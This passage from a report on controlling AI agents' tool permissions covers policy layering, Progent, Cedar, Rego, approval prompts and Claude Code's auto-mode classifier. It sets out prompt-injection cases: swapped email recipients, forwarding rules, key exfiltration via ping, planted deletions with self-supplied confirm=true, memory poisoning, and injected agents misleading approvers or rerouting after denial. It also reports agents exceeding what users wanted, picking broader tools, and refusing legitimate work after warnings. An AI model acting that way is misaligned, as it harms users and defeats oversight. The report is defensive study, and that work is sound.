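*A*(*P*_org) ∩ *A*(*P*_developer) ∩ *A*(*P*_user)

When layers of access rules are combined by intersection, adding a layer can remove allowed calls but can't add any. The drawback is that every layer has to allow everything the agent needs. A user who has written no rules would otherwise block every call, so the software has to treat an empty layer as allowing everything.

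Existing systems often combine rules differently. The table shows three methods for two layers. Layer 1 is the higher layer, and *L* and *F* again stand for the calls that match allow and forbid rules.

| Method | Calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Every layer must allow the call | *A*(*P*₁) ∩ *A*(*P*₂) |
| The highest layer with a matching rule decides | *A*(*P*₁) ∪ (*A*(*P*₂) ∖ *F*₁) |
| All rules go into one pool, and forbid rules win | (*L*₁ ∪ *L*₂) ∖ (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂) |

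Progent uses the second method. It checks a lower layer only when the higher one has no matching rule. Shi and colleagues describe lower layers as further restricting what the higher ones leave open, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that. If the employer's policy doesn't mention `create_mail_rule`, the user's policy can allow it. And if the employer allows email to all company addresses, a user's rule against emailing all staff has no effect, because the employer's rule already matches and Progent never checks the user's rule.

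Claude Code pools its rules and checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first match decides, even if another rule is more specific. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the example of a deny rule for `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud. The rule also blocks `aws s3 ls`, a harmless command that lists stored files, even if another rule allows that command by name.

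The rules come from several files, including one shared by a team, one for a developer's personal choices on a project and one for all of that developer's projects. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post on these settings, warns that lists from different files merge, so a short list of allowed commands in one project doesn't cancel a broader one in the developer's general settings. A developer who wants a project to be stricter has to write deny rules.

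With either of the last two methods, the employer's policy limits the other layers only where it explicitly forbids something. Leaving a tool out of the employer's policy doesn't stop another layer from allowing it, although default denial may make the tool seem blocked when the employer tests its policy alone.

### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Companies use general policy languages to control access to their software, and some now apply them to agents. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, developed one called Cedar and uses it in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. A forbid rule overrides a permit rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

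Rule 2 could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example" };
```

The `principal` is whoever the agent is acting for. A rule can combine facts about the principal with the arguments of the tool call. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent may apply a bulk discount only to Platinum-tier customers who order at least 50 items. An injection could influence the order quantity, because it comes from the model's tool call, but the customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model can't change. Progent's conditions cover only the tool's arguments, so a Progent rule would need to get the tier from somewhere else.

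The gateway can also detect when the current policy would deny a tool whatever its arguments. It then leaves that tool out of the list it gives the agent, so the model is never told that the tool exists.

Open Policy Agent is a policy engine that works with any kind of application. The application sends it a description of the request as structured data, and it returns a decision based on rules in a language called Rego:

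```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    endswith(input.args.to, "@ourfirm.example")
}
```

Rego gives policy writers more freedom than Cedar, but also more to get right. It has no built-in forbid effect, so they have to decide how permissions and prohibitions combine. They also have to make denial the default themselves. Without the first line, a call that matches no rule produces no decision, and the application has to treat that as a refusal. Cedar's designers left out features such as loops so that software can analyse policies mathematically. A team that already runs Open Policy Agent elsewhere may find it more useful to have the same engine for agents than to have that analysis.

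In September 2026, AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies using or developing agents, written mainly by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they call denying tool calls by default the most critical architectural pattern for agent security, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to implement it. They also want high-impact actions referred to a person, whatever the system's confidence level. AWS sells a product built on Cedar, so it is not neutral, but the reasoning is sound. Monitoring takes time to establish an agent's normal behaviour (the guidance suggests at least 30 days of data), while default denial works from the first call.

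A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so the agent must have no other route to the mail server.

### What hand-written rules have achieved in tests

Hand-written rules achieved their best result on the Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of ten agent scenarios in which attackers supply malicious tools and plant text telling the agent to use them. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on it with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence, 3.9% with model-generated rules, and 0% with hand-written rules.

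The people who wrote those rules knew which tools were trustworthy. They allowed only those tools, and no user task in the benchmark needed any others. Since the attacks depend on the attacker's tools, their success rate was certain to be zero. In earlier tests, Shi and colleagues found that most failures of the generated rules involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of real ones. They doubt that a person who didn't know which tools to trust could have told them apart either.

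This advantage is real, because developers normally know which tools they have installed. But the test provides little evidence of how well people write conditions on arguments, which is the hard part for a tool like `send_email` that both the user and the attacker want to use.

An earlier version of the Progent paper includes a second test of this kind. The agent answers questions about medical records by writing code, and the attack poisons its memory to make it delete a database. The researchers forbade the function that deletes databases and another that runs arbitrary database commands. No attack succeeded, and the agent did almost as well as before on ordinary questions. After a refusal, it often wrote new code that did the job properly. This is a good reason to use fallbacks that explain the problem. Here too, the researchers knew in advance that no legitimate task required the forbidden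 functions.

On AgentDojo, where attackers mostly misuse legitimate tools, the team wrote only a few rules by hand. These rules allowed harmless tools that read data, and a model generated the other rules.

### Mistakes that software can and can't find

The guarantees of a system like Progent depend on rules that are both correct and complete, and Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, consider writing them by hand error-prone. Some errors are easy to find automatically. Cedar's analysis tool turns each rule into a logical formula and looks for several kinds of mistake, which AWS illustrates with a shop's agent:

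- *A rule that can never apply.* It permits refunds for customers who are in both the Gold tier and the Platinum tier. The author meant "or".
- *A rule that always applies.* It permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or if it is below 100.
- *Rules that conflict.* One permits Gold customers to have refunds below $100. Another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so the first has no effect.
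- *An edit that loosens a rule by accident.* A rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An editor adds a second condition to the exception, so that it covers only orders of more than 200. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but a customer who orders 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old rule refused.

The last check compares *A*(*P*) before and after an edit. In the Project X example, it would have flagged the new policy as more permissive, but the administrator already knew that and might have gone ahead with the edit.

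Progent has two simpler checks. One finds conditions that don't suit an argument's type, and the other warns the author when two rules for the same tool can match the same call.

None of these checks can establish that a policy matches what its author wanted. The Cedar and Rego rules above contain an error of this sort. Both accept any text that ends in `@ourfirm.example`, so they would accept this value for `to`:

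`mallory@evil.example,dana@ourfirm.example`

If the mail tool treats a comma as a separator between recipients, Mallory gets a copy. Rule 2 in the Progent policy rejects this value because its pattern allows no commas. But that pattern would also fail without the `$` at the end, because it would then accept `dana@ourfirm.example.evil.example`, an address on the attacker's domain. In both cases the policy is consistent, but the mistake is about how email addresses and the mail tool work, and a policy analyser has no information about either.

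Keeping the rules complete is a problem whenever the set of tools changes. Suppose the developer gives the agent a calendar tool and allows it without conditions. An attacker can then have the agent invite an outsider to a meeting and paste the inbox into the invitation. Under default denial, the new tool doesn't work until somebody writes a rule for it, which gives the developer a chance to consider this risk. Shi and colleagues advise rule writers to consider the data as well as the action. A tool that only reads data is harmless if it reads weather forecasts but risky if it reads health records.

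### One policy for every task

The Project X policy allows the assistant to email any colleague. If the user asks only for a summary of their unread emails, the assistant doesn't need to send anything, but an injection can still make it email the summary to a dishonest colleague. If the user asks for a summary of the last quarter, the seven-day limit in rule 1 blocks a legitimate request.

An administrator can fix the second problem only by making the first worse. Raising the limit to 90 days would allow the quarterly summary but also let an injection collect 90 days of email during every other task. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks. Villa and colleagues report that the designers of Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request, make the same argument.

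Fixed conditions on arguments also can't depend on what happened earlier in the task. Rule 2 can't limit the assistant to one email or treat an email differently after the assistant has read a stranger's message. The second restriction needs labels like those in FIDES.

A standing policy works best for actions that are never part of the agent's job, no matter who asks. For example, few people want an office assistant to create forwarding rules, and those who do can create them by hand.

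### Tools that accept almost any command

`send_email` has three arguments with clear meanings, while a shell takes a single line of text that can start almost any program on the computer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap between how people state a policy, such as "do not share sensitive data", and the level at which software can enforce it.

If a developer forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with `find . -delete` or a short Python program. Nobody can put every such alternative on the forbidden list. Allowing only a few known commands is safer, but Claude Code's list of commands that needed no approval included `ping`, which an attacker used to send out secret keys.

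Claude Code's developers have closed some of the obvious loopholes. A shell command can begin with a variable assignment, as in `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/`. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a deny rule for `rm` still matches this command, whereas an allow rule ignores only assignments known to be safe. Claude Code also follows links between files, so if a link inside an allowed folder points to the user's private key, the rules for the key's real location apply. These precautions are sensible, but needing so many of them suggests that text patterns describe poorly what a command does.

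A developer can avoid the problem by denying the shell. In Claude Code, a deny rule with only the tool's name removes the tool from the model's context, while a rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Most coding agents need a shell, however, so a sandbox limits them more dependably. Clicks on a screen are as hard to describe in rules as shell commands. Shi and colleagues suggest confining clicks to one region of the screen, but haven't built such rules.

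### How well people write rules

Direct measurements of how accurately people write policies for agents are hard to find. Two studies from August 2026 come close, and both suggest that many people never write an enforceable rule.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, in which developers give Claude Code instructions in ordinary English. A model picked out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but Claude Code's permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't check the content of a commit for secrets. For rules without a matching control, developers have to add their own checks or rely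 on the model to follow the rule, which it may not do if it follows an injected instruction.

Developers can't tell from the file which rules are enforceable. Yan didn't examine whether developers had turned on the controls that do exist, so the share of rules actually enforced could be even lower. The method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files that a practitioner read in full, and the rules it missed might match existing controls more or less often than the ones it found.

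The other study tested people without a software background. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The agent took these seven actions on its own, without an injection, but an attacker could use one to request much the same things.

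In one group, 35 people each wrote four standing rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. Only 16 rules were "never", and 10 of those concerned private data.

This group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. A second group, which had to approve or refuse every action, blocked about 60%. The assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules. The few firm rules did reasonably well. "Never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions and "allow" rules let 15 through, although people who choose "never" may just be more cautious. The "ask" rules did much worse, as participants approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions that the software referred to them.

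Rules written in everyday terms also have to be matched to the tools they cover. Yan built a component in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads each tool's description and decides whether the tool can spend, send, delete and so on. In a test on 120 tools that people had labelled by hand, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test used honest descriptions, but an attacker who supplies a tool can also write its description. Yan concludes that the component isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

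## Rules generated for each task and approved by the user

A fixed policy broad enough to cover every request permits more than most requests need, so some systems write a new policy for each one. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) write in *Contextual Agent Security* that a personal security expert would ideally draft a policy for every situation. Because that is impractical, they have a language model draft the policy and ordinary software enforce it.

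The drafting model is safe from indirect injection as long as it reads only what the user wrote. But a policy drafted this way has the same weakness as a fixed plan. Wang and colleagues point out that agents often choose their next step based on something they read during the task, such as a configuration file. The policy will therefore block some legitimate steps, and somebody has to decide whether to loosen it. Progent, Conseca and DRIFT handle that decision in different ways.

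### How Progent changes a policy during a task

Progent uses the rule language from the previous section. Shi and colleagues add a cycle that writes and revises the rules:

1. **Draft.** A model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the first policy.
2. **Check.** Software checks each tool call against the current policy *P*.
3. **Consider an update.** A model looks at the request, the tools and the latest call, but not the call's result, and decides whether the policy might need to change. After a call that only sends an email, the answer is normally no.
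4. **Propose.** If the answer is yes, the model reads the result as well and writes a new policy *P*′.
5. **Compare.** A solver tests whether *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. If so, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

The solver can't compare the two policies call by call, because a tool like `send_email` has endlessly many possible arguments. Instead it treats each policy as a logical formula. For a tool *t* with arguments *v*, the formula Φ is true if no forbid rule matches and at least one allow rule does. The solver then searches for a *v* that satisfies

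Φ_*P*′,*t*(*v*) and not Φ_*P*,*t*(*v*)

which would be a call that only the new policy allows. If no tool has one, the update is a narrowing. Swapping one permitted recipient for another counts as an expansion, even though the list is no longer than before.

Between approvals, the permitted calls can therefore only shrink:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. Even if an injection completely fools both the agent and the model that proposes updates, it can't add a permission without someone's approval.

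The guarantee doesn't cover the first policy, which matters in the Project X task. The user hasn't said who the project lead is, so the drafting model has two reasonable options. It can leave out `send_email` until the agent has read the thread. Allowing the lead's address is then an expansion, so the user sees the address before any email is sent. Or it can allow email to any address, because the right one is still unknown. If the attacker's message then gives a false address for the project lead, restricting `send_email` to that address is a narrowing, and Progent applies it without asking for approval. The recipient swap succeeds even though the solver worked correctly. Both drafts omit `create_mail_rule`, so adding it would need approval.

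Narrowing can also do harm by itself, because an attacker who wants the task to fail could try to get the model to remove a permission that the task needs. Shi and colleagues consider narrowing safe because it only removes permissions.

Villa and colleagues object that the model proposing updates reads untrusted results, so an injection could cause it to relax the rules. They would prefer a separate model that evaluates updates in isolation. Their description of Progent omits the containment test, which prevents this as long as whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones.

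### Progent's results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling expansions. GPT-4o was both the agent and the model that writes policies, and every protected run also used the hand-written rules that allow harmless reading tools:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
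| Careful reviewer checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The containment test contributed nothing to the headline attack success rate of 1.0%, because the software approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user. The low rate therefore comes from GPT-4o writing sensible policies, and the first draft produced most of the improvement. Updates lowered attack success further, presumably because many of them tightened the rules. Denying every expansion was slightly more secure than approving every one.

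The 0% result depends on an assumed reviewer with strong security awareness. According to the paper's appendix, this user would never allow `send_money` without limiting the recipient and would reject any update that adds a malicious address. The paper reports no study of real users. Because the reviewer is assumed to recognise malicious addresses, attacks that depend on them will fail, so this row is better read as an upper limit on what approval could achieve.

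Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that users would seldom be interrupted. But the hand-written rules had already allowed most reading, and few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan. A programmer's agent that discovers what it needs as it goes would probably ask more often. (Shi and colleagues also left out two injections that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, since Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions.)

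Progent was also effective with other models. The attack success rate stayed below 5% whichever model wrote the policies. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### Conseca and trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes the policy once and doesn't change it during the task. To improve the policy, it gives the drafting model some trusted context along with the request. In the prototype, this context included the user's name, the date, known email addresses, and file and folder names.

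In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy allows `send_email` if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids `delete_email`. Each rule includes a short reason in English, so a user or auditor can compare the rule with its purpose. The developer can have the user approve the whole policy before the agent starts.

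The rule about the subject line shows how a generated policy can be strict without adding much security. It would block a reply headed "Re: server down", but a hijacked agent could easily satisfy the rule by putting "urgent" in the subject.

For Project X, the trusted context could include the company's addresses but not the thread that names the lead. Conseca could limit the summary's recipients to colleagues, which would exclude outsiders but not a dishonest colleague. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the design works poorly when the necessary actions depend on untrusted data, as in a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

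Adding trusted context improves the policy but gives attackers more ways to influence it. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address is long enough to hold an instruction. File names have the same weakness if the agent saves attachments under the names that senders gave them.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent, the Conseca prototype completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 tasks. The agent completed 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The security test used a single planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said. That is the right behaviour, but a test with one injection provides very little evidence of how well Conseca prevents attacks.

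Villa and colleagues raise two objections to Conseca. The first is that it checks each action separately, so a hijacked agent could reach a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. This is a real gap, and Tsai and Bagdasarian list rules about sequences of actions as future work. The second is that using a language model to protect a language model only adds another target. That seems too strong, because an attacker can't get text to the drafting model unless the developer has trusted a source that strangers can write to.

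### DRIFT and a model that judges deviations

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a model approve most changes. The system has three parts. The planner reads the request and writes the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for the arguments of each. The validator compares the agent's calls with this plan. The isolator reads every tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent sees them.

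When the agent departs from the planned sequence, the validator first classifies the tool as reading data, writing data or acting on the outside world. It allows any reading tool. For the others, a model checks whether the call fits what the user wanted. If it does, the validator adds the call to the plan. If not, DRIFT asks the user.

Tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini show what each part contributes:

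| Parts in use | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The validator recovers about three-quarters of the usefulness lost to the fixed plan, but attack success more than doubles because a model can misclassify an attacker's step as helpful. The isolator then brings attack success back down, but it is a detector, and adaptive attacks have broken most detectors. Two attacks on the isolator raised DRIFT's attack success rate only to about 2%, but both involved far less effort than the attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

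Allowing every read is also risky. In the Project X task, an injected agent could read the whole mailbox and paste its contents into the one email the plan allows.

No people took part in these tests. Whenever DRIFT would have asked the user, the software counted the answer as a refusal.

### What an approval request has to show

Progent and DRIFT leave the hardest decisions to the user, so their security depends partly on what the user sees. The request "Allow `send_email`?" would not help the Project X user notice a swapped recipient. A useful request would show the address, state that the user has never written to it, and identify the message it came from. For a forwarding rule, the request would state that every future email will go to an outsider until somebody deletes the rule.

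Current products often show users much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of the command's effect. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code is in the script.

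Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about an action's type, its consequences, and whether they could undo them. The paper suggests that approval prompts should show how recoverable an action is. Deleting a file that has a backup would then look different from deleting the only copy.

The approval options matter too. Many products offer "Allow once" and "Always allow", and the second covers every future use of the tool. A user who chooses "Always allow" so that an email tool can send a brochure has also allowed it to send their tax return to a stranger. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower options, such as allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient. ConLeash records where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. Later calls within the approved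 limits go ahead, and the user is asked again about any other call. A model translates each call into these terms, and a solver checks it against the limits, much as in Progent.

In one study, 16 participants chose "Always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions when it was limited in this way, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. The narrower permissions then covered 41.9% of tool calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Participants could also state firm rules in ordinary English, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 they wrote. It failed on vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". The study was small and measured how people used the prompts, not whether they spotted injections.

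### How often people approve the wrong thing

Before that study began, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Only three said they read prompts carefully.

Product data is consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth considering. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

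A more direct test involved 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so people might be more careful on real projects. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

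Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people approve unwanted actions. In Yan's study of people without a software background, one group of 44 saw only the actions that a model had not cleared. The model referred all seven unwanted actions and just three of the 11 necessary ones to them, so each participant had ten prompts instead of 18, in a session that took about 11 minutes. They still approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18.

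People's approvals depended more on the action than on the number of prompts. Over 80% of people in both groups approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but fewer than 30% approved a public post about the user's travels. People seem to judge whether an action is reasonable rather than whether they asked for it. Some may also have welcomed the extra help, since "unwanted" here means only that the task didn't call for the action.

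### Attacks aimed at the approver

An attacker who knows that a person has to approve an action can design the injection to mislead that person. In the recipient swap, for example, if the email claims that Maria has taken over the project and the agent asks whether to send her the summary, a busy user will probably say yes.

An injected agent can also write the explanation for its request, and it can put the harmful part in a script so that the approval prompt shows only a routine command. It could ask for many harmless approvals first, to exploit the decline that Anthropic measured. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a denial, so a user who refuses one request may then face another that looks different but has the same effect.

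Shi and colleagues tested part of this threat by adding text to the injections that told Progent's updating model to permit the attacker's tools. They assumed a user who approves everything, and also used an automated method to search for better injections. Attack success rose only marginally. The updating model must have resisted most of these attempts, since nothing else would have blocked them, so the test is little evidence of whether a person would notice a bad request.

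### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

Anthropic addresses careless approval with auto mode, a model review that became Claude Code's default on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March version.

Tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A language model classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so an injection in a web page can't reach it directly. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't use them to get a harmful action approved. A human approver usually does see these explanations and can be misled by them.

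The classifier has a fast first stage, which gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

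A classifier that doesn't receive tool results can't check whether the agent found a value in a reliable place or made it up. In the Project X task, it would receive an address and the words "the project lead named in the thread", but not the thread, so it couldn't check whether the address was the project lead's.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. When Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions with another coding assistant, auto mode stopped six of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously authorised, while ConLeash caught 278. These results are compatible because auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and most of the 291 calls were ordinary operations in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder in a different project. The comparison also favours ConLeash, because the calls were classified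 using its designers' own definition of a boundary.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 indirect injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without it, and with no permission checks at all, the average was only 0.09%, so the models deserve most of the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better idea of what automatic review can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer. (OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.)

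These checks review actions more carefully than most users do, but they offer no guarantee like Progent's, because a model makes the final decision. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

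## How over-broad permissions let an injection tamper with data and with the controls

An attacker who takes over an agent starts with only the permissions the agent has. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do beyond its task, especially what it can change. If it can change the settings that determine its own permissions, the attacker can use a few unneeded permissions to gain many more.

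### Excess permission

Let *N*(*t*) be the set of calls that task *t* needs. With *A*(*P*) again standing for the calls that policy *P* allows, the excess permission is

*E*(*P*, *t*) = *A*(*P*) ∖ *N*(*t*)

The Project X task needs one search for "Project X" and one email to the project lead. The company's original four-rule policy allows any search of the past seven days and an email to any colleague. In a company of 200 people, the user can therefore email 199 colleagues, 198 more than the task needs. An injection that sends the summary to a dishonest colleague uses this excess. Nobody can specify the correct text of the summary in advance, so *N*(*t*) has to include emails with wrong figures, and an injection can falsify the budget figure without using any excess permission.

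*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a tool required for a task can still have more permission than the task needs. In its experiment, a user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one titled "old draft". The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Four of the five low-cost models tested did so in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. The agent needed the delete tool, but not permission to delete every note. A rule allowing the tool to delete only "old draft" would have blocked the second deletion.

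The source of an injection often has some legitimate authority, but not over the thing it changes. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work with software run by another team. That team's test service is allowed to report its own errors, but not to change files on the developer's computer. If its error message lists loosening a file's permissions as the fix, the agent may do that with the developer's authority. Such attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials in a research set-up. They succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Telling the agent explicitly which operations to avoid reduced the attacks, but the agent then refused a lot of legitimate work.

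### Where the excess comes from

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user signs in with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools and can use them in every repository that the user can access. The excess takes four forms:

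- *Unneeded tools.* The assistant has about 38 tools that have nothing to do with the request.
- *Write access where reading would do.* Sixteen of the tools can change something, and this task changes nothing.
- *Unrestricted arguments.* Even the two tools it needs work on every repository. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, describes a similar case, a file tool that can read and write the whole home directory when it needs one project folder.
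- *Shared or long-lived credentials.* The token remains valid after the task, with the same permissions. If several agents share it, nobody can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

These forms multiply, so an assistant with 40 tools and access to a user's 50 repositories has roughly 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two. The excess also tends to grow. *MCP-38* points out that developers request more permissions when they add features but don't give up the old permissions when they retire features.

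### How much excess agents have in practice

Most agents use accounts and tokens that companies set up for people and ordinary software, and these already had too many permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one security vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. In another study they cite, 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

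Most measurements of agents themselves concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the agent, called the host, connects to it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 servers for *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They found network operations in 1,438, operations such as starting other programs in 1,237, and file operations in 613. These are counts of what the servers can do, and some servers surely need these abilities. It is more worrying that servers on a user's own computer usually run with the user's full access, so a server that needs one folder gets the same access as one that needs them all.

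Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers on the public internet in July 2026. Of 414 servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the usual standard for checking who may use a service. In a larger set of 640 servers, 687 tools could run shell commands without access control. A server that searches public documentation may not need a login, but there seems to be no good reason to let anyone on the internet run shell commands.

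Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation step (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). Destructive tools are those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run any command. Among 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents, 32 had no approval step by default. Some server developers said they had left confirmation to the host, while toolkit developers had left it to whoever builds the application.

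A further 9% or so of the destructive tools require confirmation but let the model supply it by including an argument such as `confirm=true` in the call. In the experiment with the notes, models that tried the planted deletion supplied this argument successfully in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the injection hadn't mentioned it. This kind of confirmation may prevent accidents, but it gives no protection once an injection has persuaded the model.

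Agents also choose broader tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after a narrow tool had failed: five times as its first choice, 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two. The failures were temporary errors, such as lost connections, which a broader tool wouldn't fix. An attacker who could make a narrow tool fail might therefore push an agent towards a broader one without injecting any text. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so current rates may well be lower.

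### What an injection can alter

Changes to records and messages are the simplest kind of tampering. They can be hard to undo even when somebody notices them, because nobody can recall a sent email and other people may already have acted on a false record.

**Stored memory** lets an injection outlast the session in which the agent read it. Many assistants save facts and preferences at the end of a session and load the relevant ones before the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely says the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent with memory may save this as a preference and leak every invoice from then on, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

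The team planted one poisoned tool result in each of 155 task sequences and followed it through five memory systems. All five were susceptible, to very different degrees. Tailoring the injection to the memory system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%. The false memory could last in two ways. Sometimes the original entry stayed and the agent kept retrieving it. Other times the agent acted on the entry and then saved a record of what it had done, which created a second poisoned memory that would remain even if the first were deleted.

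Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about the user, and that defences written into the prompt worked inconsistently.

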